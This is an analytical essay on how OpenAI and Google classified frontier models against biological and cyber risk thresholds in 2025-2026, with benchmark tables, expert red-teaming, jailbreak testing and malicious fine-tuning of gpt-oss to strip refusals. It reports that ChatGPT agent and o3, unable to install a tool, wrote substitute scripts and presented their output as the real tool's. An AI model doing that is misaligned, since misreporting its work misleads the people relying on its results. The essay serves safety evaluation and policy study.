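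In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (18 June 2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High, but he gave no date. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from the same month, says the company was already putting mitigations in place while it invested in further research, such as laboratory studies with novices.

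The first claim is well documented, at least as a record of OpenAI's beliefs. In February and April, before it had any High classification to justify, the company described its models as close to the threshold. But it did not treat that as a reason to apply the High safeguards. Either ChatGPT agent provided new evidence, or OpenAI had become stricter about the evidence it already had.

### ChatGPT agent on OpenAI's own tests

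ChatGPT agent belongs to the same model family as o3. It combines the search abilities of deep research with a visual browser for operating websites and a terminal for running code. OpenAI tested the agent on much the same biology questions it had used since February. The table gives the results for four releases on the three tests with human scores for comparison.

| Test | Human scores | Deep research (February) | o3 (April) | ChatGPT agent (July) | gpt-5-thinking (August) |
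|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average 40%; median expert 22.1% in the harder August format | Up to 62% | Above average | No higher than earlier models | Above the median expert |
| Open-ended protocol questions, 108 questions | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Up to 28% | Up to 43%, later revised down | Best score, but below 42% | Below ChatGPT agent |
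| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Up to 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80%, below o3 |

SecureBio supplied the virology questions, which test whether a model can work out how to fix a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong. ChatGPT agent did no better on them than earlier models. Even GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, scored above the human average, so a score above that average gave little indication of how close a model was to the High threshold.

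For the protocol test, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions published by FutureHouse, a research organisation, to short-answer questions. Each question introduces a serious error into a common laboratory protocol, describes the failed result and asks for a correction. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. A helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent with web access scored higher than any earlier model but lower than the median expert.

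The third test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. OpenAI created the multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them, so a model cannot look up the answers. ChatGPT agent scored above the 80th-percentile expert but below the experts' consensus, as OpenAI's deep research had in February.

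Two further assessments showed little change. ChatGPT agent scored above 20 per cent on long written questions about each of the five stages of making a biological threat, but so did o3 with web access. OpenAI had warned in April that this test was approaching saturation. Signature Science tested whether the model could help design new weapons, a concern at the Critical level. Its experts found that the model could summarise published work well but did not significantly help them design new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

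These results support an "incremental improvement" at most, since the model set a new best score only on the protocol test. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, also found that the model performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. None of the tests measured uplift directly. OpenAI ran a trial with novices, but they used a version with its safeguards on, so the trial measured how well the safeguards worked more than what the model could do. Anthropic's trial had small groups but came closer to measuring uplift, which both companies' thresholds concern.

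### What SecureBio and the seven experts found

The stronger evidence of a change came from eight members of SecureBio's AI group, who used the helpful-only version. They judged it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources, and roughly equal on tasks that don't. They considered this a qualitatively new ability that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

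SecureBio's clearest result came from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that only a few scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten that depend mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 typically gets wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Ten questions are too few to show the size of the improvement. If o3 had a 15 per cent chance on each question, it would get four or more right about 5 per cent of the time by luck. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually failed, which could make o3 look worse than it is. If its true rate was 20 per cent, that chance rises to 12 per cent. The result is good evidence of some improvement at searching the literature, as expected from a model built for searching, but weak evidence of anything broader.

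ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 on SecureBio's other question sets. It answered the 10 control questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and failed the 15 hard ones, much as o3 did. It scored below o3 on two unpublished sets, covering human pathogens and molecular biology, but these results are doubtful because the product apparently changed during testing, and the model began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches.

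The model had mixed results on tasks that required software. It got a perfect score for designing DNA fragments in nearly every run, and it partly succeeded at a simulated task of acquiring a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On a protein-design task, it could not install the required tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's, as o3 had also done.

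Two SecureBio virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours trying to get harmful help from the model. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models. It could also handle background, experimental design and practical advice in one long request, which they thought made a path to harm clearer.

OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each and fill in a survey. On average, they rated it equal to a subject expert on tasks such as explaining protocols and troubleshooting. They rated it lower on tasks that required tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. The average success rating across the tasks they tried was about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

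The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, but mainly for graduate students and researchers from other fields who had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought the model could cut days of research to minutes. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill, and the model gave some wrong details that could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. In their view, the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

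OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, defined in its framework as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The strongest uplift the experts described was for people with laboratory experience, who are already past that level. In its threat analysis, OpenAI treats direct help to experts as an additional danger outside the High threshold, and it says it mitigated that danger too. The evidence therefore supported precaution more strongly than it supported the claim that the model met the definition of High.

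### gpt-5-thinking: the same classification for a different reason

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August. In its introduction, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains the classification of gpt-5-thinking in the same terms OpenAI used in July. Unlike the July report, it also states, in the detailed section on biology, that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability and that OpenAI was treating it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

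OpenAI repeated the three tests in the table above, but the results showed hardly any gain, so they could not have supported the July argument a second time. SecureBio had made the virology questions harder by requiring models to select every correct answer, and all the models still beat the median expert. ChatGPT agent still had the best score on the protocol questions, as did o3 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI also found that the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking could combine information on all five stages of making a biological threat, as earlier models could.

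OpenAI added a test, TroubleshootingBench, because models can find published protocols online. PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure they wrote three questions, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4 per cent, as an indicative threshold. gpt-5-thinking scored highest of the models tested, one percentage point above o3.

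SecureBio again tested the model independently, running each question set ten times. The table shows average scores with standard deviations.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 ± 1.7% | 42.0 ± 0.9% | 37.7 ± 1.9% | – | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0 ± 1.8% | 44.8 ± 3.3% | 40.6 ± 2.5% | 40.4 ± 2.9% | – |
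| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 ± 3.2% | 58.3 ± 2.1% | 42.9 ± 2.6% | 46.0 ± 2.2% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 ± 1.3% | 49.2 ± 2.1% | 48.2 ± 1.9% | 41.1 ± 1.3% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 ± 2.9% | 44.1 ± 3.3% | 46.6 ± 2.6% | 47.3 ± 3.1% | – |

SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking performed similarly to o3, and the scores support this. The ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking was clearly worse than the ordinary version of o3 on human pathogens, probably a little better on World-Class Biology, and about equal on the rest. The models were also similar overall on tasks requiring software or long plans. The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 on a plasmid-design task, against 0.830 for o3. It did better than o3 at designing DNA fragments that would evade screening (0.579 against 0.493) and somewhat worse at automating a laboratory procedure (0.15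 against 0.22).

The helpful-only scores are a reason to doubt the method. On the pathogen test, the helpful-only versions of both models scored 11 to 12 points lower than the ordinary ones, although SecureBio reported that refusals on these question sets were rare or absent. Either the training that removed the refusals also removed some ability, or the versions differed in some other way. The seven-point gain of the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking in molecular biology is probably an artefact of this kind, since the ordinary o3 scored 49.2 per cent, higher than either version of gpt-5-thinking.

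On the published evidence, gpt-5-thinking was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had judged not to be High in April. The readiness argument explains why OpenAI could still classify them differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers an incremental update only if its capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one that OpenAI found to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. If OpenAI had judged gpt-5-thinking to be below High, it could have released a series of small updates without a full new assessment, and one of them might have crossed the threshold. OpenAI instead classified the first version as High, which put the safeguards in place for its successors.

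OpenAI applied the same reasoning to gpt-5-thinking when it runs several lines of thought in parallel, which can raise its scores on some tests. OpenAI tested that version separately in biology because the model was near the threshold, and treated it as High as well.

### Whether small gains add up

The July argument is right that comparing each model only with the one before can miss gains that add up. Deep research scored 28 per cent on the protocol questions, 14 points below the median expert. Five successive models could each improve by 3 points and pass the median expert while a developer was still waiting for a clear jump between one model and the next. A 3-point gain is smaller than the standard error of a score near 35 per cent on 108 questions, which is about 4.6 points if the questions are treated as a sample of those OpenAI might have asked. Some of this error cancels when two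 models answer the same questions.

The remedy is to measure each model against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's definition of High already does this, since it uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline rather than o3. The question in July should therefore have been whether all the gains since 2021 amounted to meaningful help, rather than whether ChatGPT agent was much better than its predecessor. The cumulative argument corrects the habit of comparing each model with the last one, which the framework never required.

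The second factual claim, that models were still moving towards the threshold, has weaker support. From February to August, OpenAI's leading models beat the human comparison score on virology in both the original and the harder format. On tacit knowledge they stayed between the 80th-percentile expert and the experts' consensus, and on the protocol questions they stayed below the consensus. Progress was clearest on the protocol questions and in ChatGPT agent's literature searches. gpt-5-thinking made little further progress and did worse on some tests. Small gains take a model across a threshold only if they keep accumulating, and some of the tests available in 2025 were too saturated, and others too noisy, to show whether they did.

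OpenAI also did not specify what would have led it to the opposite decision, such as a test score that would have cleared ChatGPT agent. In April, a helpful-only version of o3 scored 43 per cent on the protocol questions, just above the median expert, and OpenAI concluded that o3 was not High. In July, ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert, but OpenAI treated it as High. The description "on the cusp" was compatible with no High safeguards in February and April and with full High safeguards in August.

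The argument that small gains should be counted together would also have supported treating o3 as High in April. It justifies acting at some point in the series but does not identify when. The August argument about readiness depends even less on test results, because OpenAI could make it about any leading model that it expected to update. Only a clear fall in capability, or a new belief that progress had stopped, would count against it.

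Other factors probably decided the timing. SecureBio's findings about searching were new in July, and so was a product that could act on the web for its users. OpenAI had also spent months building safeguards and had publicly forecast that a successor to o3 would reach High. A company in that position gives up little by classifying the next model as High. As with Claude Opus 4, the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with the same evidence but no safeguards ready.

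### Judgement or a numerical trigger

OpenAI could have avoided this uncertainty by fixing a score in advance and applying the safeguards to any model that reached it, but the events of 2025 are a good argument against doing that mechanically. OpenAI later found that contamination (answers or hints that a model can find online) had affected o3's score of 43 per cent, and it published a lower figure in July. If the trigger had been the median expert's 42 per cent, o3 would have reached it in April with an inflated score, and ChatGPT agent would have fallen short in July, even though SecureBio considered it the more useful model for an attacker.

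Using a fixed score as a trigger would have caused other problems too. The change to the product during SecureBio's tests lowered the scores on two question sets for reasons unrelated to what the model knew. When SecureBio changed the format of the virology test, the human baseline fell from an average of 40 per cent to an expert median of 22.1 per cent, so a trigger written for the old format would have been meaningless in the new one. The virologists also noticed that the model could take on several parts of a harmful project at once, which no existing score measured.

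Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision not to wait for proof. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes him as saying that he could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. Barak argued that materials are less of a barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said an unprotected ChatGPT agent could narrow the gap in knowledge. The experts' survey supports him on that point, but it also suggests that the gap in laboratory skill would remain.

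Biosecurity specialists outside the company welcomed the decision. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls the classification a "significant step" and says the approach puts safety and security first.

The objection is that judgement can err in either direction, and outsiders cannot tell in advance which. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, argues that OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do, but a decision to release requires an upper bound. The commentary proposes adding a safety buffer to the measured results, based on a conservative estimate of what better prompting and better tests would reveal, and notes that the framework mentions none. It also objects that the definition of High leaves unclear whether a model must enable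 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Until that is settled, two careful people can reach opposite conclusions from the seven experts' survey and both claim to have applied the framework.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) goes further, arguing that the framework requests evaluations without demanding them and does not guarantee the time, resources or independence they need. That reading seems too strong, since the framework says that every covered model undergoes the automated tests and that a model at High must have sufficient safeguards before release. But the duty to apply safeguards begins only once OpenAI has classified the model, and the company has the most discretion over that classification. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credits OpenAI with taking precautions and adds that the public is relying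 on the "good graces" of AI companies to do so.

The two positions can be reconciled, because the objections to a numerical trigger apply mainly when the score alone decides both when safeguards are required and when they are not. A developer could publish a score that always triggers safeguards and let its experts apply them below that score as well. Contaminated results would then sometimes lead to unnecessary safeguards, which the developer could lift after correcting the error. Under this rule, o3's score of 43 per cent would have required safeguards in April, and ChatGPT agent would still have received them in July on the judgement of SecureBio and the other experts.

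OpenAI already had part of this arrangement in its indicative thresholds, but its framework lets the Safety Advisory Group overrule them in either direction. In its reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI labelled only one biological score as an indicative threshold, 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, and it did not use that score to explain why gpt-5-thinking was High.

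## Gemini: alerts reached below the critical level

Google set an alert threshold in advance below each Critical Capability Level (CCL), whereas OpenAI's advisory group could overrule any test score that the company had set as a warning. Between the spring of 2025 and February 2026, Google reported alerts for four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never found that any of them had reached a CCL, but it released Deep Think before it had determined whether that model had.

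### An alarm and a second look

Google's two steps, early-warning tests and then a fuller assessment after an alert, rely on abilities growing in fairly small steps, which Google calls approximate continuity. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short public document on the model's abilities and safety tests, says the alert threshold is "significantly below the actual CCLs". If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL. This assumption would fail if a new model crossed the whole gap between two rounds of testing. Google also tests outside the regular schedule when a model makes an exceptional jump.

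Once a model passes the alert threshold, it can no longer be assumed to be below the critical capability level (CCL), and a fuller assessment begins. In cybersecurity, specialists study both the scores and the records of individual attempts. If they conclude that the model is below the CCL, that conclusion does not extend to its successors.

Google used its alert thresholds to decide which tests to repeat when it released a revised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May 2025. It had run its full tests on the version released on 25 March. It did not repeat the tests in biology, machine-learning research or deceptive behaviour, because the March version had stayed below those alert thresholds. The March version had crossed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, so Google reran some of the tests in that area before concluding that the new version was below the CCL.

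### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the first cyber alert

The alert concerned the CCL Cyber Uplift Level 1. Under Google's definition at the time, a model reached this level if its help cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more compared with 2024 AI tools. Such attacks include stealing sensitive data from a well-defended organisation and causing large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. A separate level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, covers models that could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for instance by automating the attacks.

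Google tested for both levels with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. On an older set of challenges, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google used this set only to judge autonomy. A model that fails such challenges cannot automate a whole attack, but it might still help a human attacker with steps that the challenges leave out.

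To measure uplift, Google built what it later called the key-skills benchmark. It studied real attacks, identified four skills they require (reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden), and matched challenges from an outside vendor to those skills. Easy challenges are at a college student's level, medium ones at a graduate student's, and hard ones at an experienced security professional's. The table gives the published results for every model that set off the cyber alert. The last column shows results on a later set of challenges that simulate complete attacks.

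| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | – | – | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

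Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL because it still failed most of the hard challenges, which the company considers representative of real attacks. It took the alert to mean that revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model at the CCL. It did not publish the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed that score narrowly or by a wide margin.

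The scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets, because Google counts a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. In later comparisons Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 or 100 attempts at each hard challenge. Counting the best attempt makes more sense here than it did in Anthropic's virology tasks, because an attacker who breaks into a system knows that the attempt has worked.

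Google responded to the alert by planning to test its models more often and speed up its work on mitigations. It did not specify a testing interval, a deadline or the mitigations.

### The late model card

Critics objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing its safety documents. The March version was available for about three weeks before the first model card appeared, so outsiders learned that the model had set off an alert only after its release.

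Google replied that the March version was an experimental release. It says in the card that it normally updates model cards as a model changes and publishes one detailed technical report per model family. The report for the 2.5 series was due after general availability, the stage that follows experimental and preview releases.

Calling the model experimental is a weak defence against concerns about misuse, since an attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google's own procedure gave it a better argument. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, and the margin is meant to cover the period until the next tests. But this only answers the charge that the release was reckless. The critics complained about disclosure, and outsiders cannot check the decision if only the developer can see the margin.

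### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: an alert in biology

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google considered it different enough from Gemini 2.5 Pro to need a full evaluation and published the results on 1 August in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

The cyber alert continued. Deep Think solved more medium challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same number of hard ones, although Google had since made a few challenges more realistic and therefore harder. The new alert was for CBRN Uplift Level 1, the CCL for helping an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties.

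Google considered Deep Think to have enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the alert threshold. It wrote that "further study is required" before a final assessment of whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL), and its summary table gives neither a yes nor a no. Google used stronger wording when explaining its safeguards, writing that "we cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the CCL. Anthropic had justified the protections for Claude Opus 4 in almost the same words.

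Google gives an exercise with experts, together with Deep Think's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. Deep Think did better than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and chemistry that Google reported, but Google treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It therefore asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through attack scenarios from the position of an actor with few resources, and to estimate how much the model would raise that actor's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

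However, the model's answers to Google's own open-ended questions did not consistently get a user through all the critical steps. Outside testers reported in interim findings that it sometimes made errors only an expert would notice, which matters a great deal when the user is a novice. Google also pointed out that a real attack requires restricted materials and specialised skills.

Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards. The company:

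- added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, at the level of both the model and the surrounding system;
- monitored use, with human reviewers checking the conversations that an automated process had flagged;
- disabled or limited accounts in serious cases of misuse;
- had red teams try to defeat the safeguards, including with jailbreaks.

Google already protected its model weights at the security level its framework recommends for this CCL. Before launch, Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case for the new measures.

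The framework did not require all of these measures after an alert. Google took the same kind of precaution as Anthropic and OpenAI by applying safeguards while it was still unclear whether Gemini had reached the CCL. In this case, the difference between the companies' written rules mattered less than their wording suggests.

The episode also cast doubt on the assumption behind the alert threshold. In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below the CBRN alert, and Google had taken this as evidence that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CCL. By August, it could not rule out that Deep Think, a model from the same family, had reached it. The procedure still worked, because the rule on exceptional jumps led Google to test Deep Think separately. But Google had no time between the alert and the doubt about the CCL to prepare safeguards, and it could release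 the model promptly only because it already had them.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* stated that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical capability level (CCL). The company did not describe that analysis.

### Gemini 3 Pro: alerts and critical levels by domain

Gemini 3 Pro was the first of these models that Google assessed under version 3.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind reported the following results.

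| Domain | Alert threshold | CCL | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Not reached | Not reached | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but too little novelty and detail to help actors with low to medium resources significantly |
| Cybersecurity | Reached | Not reached | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, but none of 13 complete attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Not reached | Not reached (exploratory level) | More effective than printed arguments at changing people's views and behaviour on most measures, but no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
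| Machine-learning research | Not reached | Neither of two levels reached | Better than Gemini 2.5 on research tasks, but total score substantially below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | No alert reported | Neither of two exploratory levels reached | 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved |

The two findings differed only in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind had expected its existing challenges to become too easy, so it worked with the same outside company to build a harder set. The original hard challenges test single difficult tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The new ones require the model to complete a whole attack, for example by scouting a network, exploiting one weakness, mapping the systems behind it and then exploiting another.

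Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 original hard challenges. The best earlier result was 6, by a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro than the two in the table above. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but specialists concluded that it could probably have solved both properly, and Google DeepMind counted them. Google DeepMind warns that the results are not strictly comparable, because Gemini 3 Pro had more time and extra tools, including web search, which may account for some of the gain. It considered measuring the newest model accurately more important than keeping the conditions constant, which is sensible for deciding on a release but makes the trend harder to interpret.

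Google DeepMind therefore relied on the new challenges to place the model below the CCL. The results were preliminary and covered only 13 challenges. If those 13 are a random sample of such attacks, a model that could complete 20 per cent of such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. The company did not publish how far the model got in each attack, so readers cannot tell a failure at the first stage from one at the last.

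The challenges also show only what the model can do alone, whereas Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns what attackers can do with its help. A skilled attacker could plan the attack, connect its stages and give the model only the difficult individual tasks, at which Gemini 3 Pro was very good. Google had treated its older set of challenges as unable to rule out uplift, because people might get help with phases that the set did not cover. The new challenges cover a wider range of attacks, but they do not test a person and a model working together.

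Google DeepMind's analysis of costs partly answers this objection. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked specialists what each phase had cost. It also estimated how much of that work AI could foreseeably automate. If all seven phases cost the same, a model that eliminated the cost of six would make the attack seven times cheaper, which is short of a factor of ten. A model can therefore help a great deal with some tasks and remain below the CCL. But Google DeepMind published no cost estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, and version 3.0 had replaced the factor of ten with uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Outsiders cannot make the same calculation under that definition.

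### Why the biological alert disappeared

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached three months earlier, even though it did significantly better on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Its LAB-Bench results included a notable gain on questions about molecular cloning.

Google DeepMind says the updated framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. The September definition of the CCL covers more actors than the old one but sets a stricter test of harm. The company also had more evidence. Its red-teamers compared the model's answers with what they could find on the web and saw minimal uplift, mostly saved time. Outside testers found that the model saved time for technically trained people but was of little use to others and sometimes set them back. Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from Panoplia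 Laboratories' randomised laboratory trial of novices, which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro among other models.

Either the new definition or the new evidence could have removed the alert. Google DeepMind did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have passed the old threshold or whether Deep Think would have passed the new one, so readers cannot separate their effects. Because Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards in place, the change had little practical effect on this release.

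Google DeepMind also described a status between an alert and a confirmed CCL. If it cannot exclude, on the evidence, that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. This makes the reasoning it had used for Deep Think a general practice, close to Anthropic's rule.

The report does not name the outside testers. Zvi, who writes an AI newsletter, objected that if the testers had been named, they could at least have confirmed the basic facts when the model came out and said that they had no serious concerns. The objection has some merit because Google DeepMind cites the testers as independent support for its findings.

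### Gemini 3.1 Pro: the same alert again

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported another cyber alert. The company had done additional testing because earlier models had passed the alert threshold. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro but did not provide the uplift required for the CCL. After accounting for cost, it also found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for each answer, than without it.

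Google DeepMind published no scores for this model in cybersecurity, the one domain where an alert was in force. The company reported that it did better than a model that had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but not whether it completed any of the 13 full attacks. In the same model card, the company did give scores for machine-learning research, where the average rose from 1.04 to 1.27 (a good human solution scores 1) and remained below the alert threshold.

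The CBRN assessment also changed slightly. Gemini 3 Pro had given "accurate and occasionally actionable" information, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable" information. Google DeepMind still considered the newer model's information too incomplete at critical stages to help an attacker significantly, and reported no alert.

### A working margin or a stuck alarm

The framework required Google to look more closely after each alert and draw up a response plan. Google did both and, going beyond the requirement, had deployed cyber mitigations by August 2025. In November it judged that they substantially reduced the risk. The framework did not specify how strong the mitigations had to be, whether a release should wait for them, or how long successive models could remain between the alert and the CCL. The effect of the alerts is also hard to determine, because Google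 DeepMind (2025), announcing version 3.0 of the framework, wrote that its standard approach includes applying mitigations before models reach CCLs.

On a favourable reading, the repeated cyber alerts show that the margin served its purpose, which is to give Google time to prepare. Google learned in the spring of 2025 that a model at the CCL might be months away. Over the following year it introduced safeguards, tested more often and built harder challenges before the old ones had become useless. The models improved a great deal in that time without reaching the CCL, according to Google's assessments. If the margin is wide, steadily improving models can be expected to trigger several alerts before they reach the CCL.

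On a less favourable reading, the alert no longer provides useful information. After Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold, stronger successors were almost certain to pass it too, so each new alert added very little information about them. The underlying test also had little room left to measure improvement once a model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges. The conclusion then depended entirely on the second assessment, which rests on expert judgement, a definition that changed in September 2025, and a set of complete attacks for which Google has published one result. An outsider therefore could not tell whether a model was far below the CCL or just below it.

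The favourable reading fits 2025 well, when the first alert led to new safeguards and better tests. By February 2026 the second reading was stronger, because the old alert threshold no longer distinguished one model from the next and Google had not announced a new one. A second alert threshold on the harder challenges, set for example at a model's first complete attack, would have made the alerts informative again. Google's framework already allowed it to move its thresholds. In April 2026 it instead added Tracked Capability Levels, another kind of threshold, in certain domains.

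Google was just as unclear about how close its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, was to the CCL. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including the CCLs for cyber uplift and for CBRN uplift in biology. An alert already means that a model may be approaching a CCL, so on its face this wording puts Argon no closer to the cyber CCL than Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 months earlier. Google's actions suggest greater concern. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google gave the model first to a group of trusted cyber defenders and was strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse before a broader release.

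## Models released without the extra safeguards

In the months when Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent received extra protections, developers released other capable models without them, as Anthropic had done with Claude Sonnet 4. These releases also help define the warning margin, since they show which models fell outside it. The table lists them, along with a 2026 model that OpenAI treated as High after not doing so for its predecessors.

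| Model | Release | Treatment in biology | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025, published weights | Not High | Tests after OpenAI had trained it for harm |
| gpt-5-main | August 2025, hosted by OpenAI | Not treated as High | Probably the type of model |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025, hosted by Anthropic | ASL-2 | Tests |
| Grok 4 | July 2025, hosted by xAI | Filters, but no comparable classification | No alert rule to apply |
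| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026, hosted by OpenAI | High | Tests in cybersecurity; less clear in biology |

### gpt-oss: weights that nobody can recall

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and run them privately, and the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Filters, monitoring and account bans work only when requests pass through a company that applies them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train a published model to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

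OpenAI therefore could not apply the High safeguards to gpt-oss as a precaution, the way it did with ChatGPT agent when it was unsure about that product. Securing weights against theft is also pointless once they are public. In practice, a High classification would probably have meant not publishing the model.

OpenAI first tested the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and found it below the indicative thresholds in all three categories its framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability by training it further, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

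Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI answered the first question. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools, which reward a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. One stage rewarded answers to unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release either version.

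Testing a helpful-only model mainly shows what the model can already do. Malicious fine-tuning also estimates what other people could add after release. This partly addresses the objection that OpenAI relies on lower bounds when a release decision needs an upper bound.

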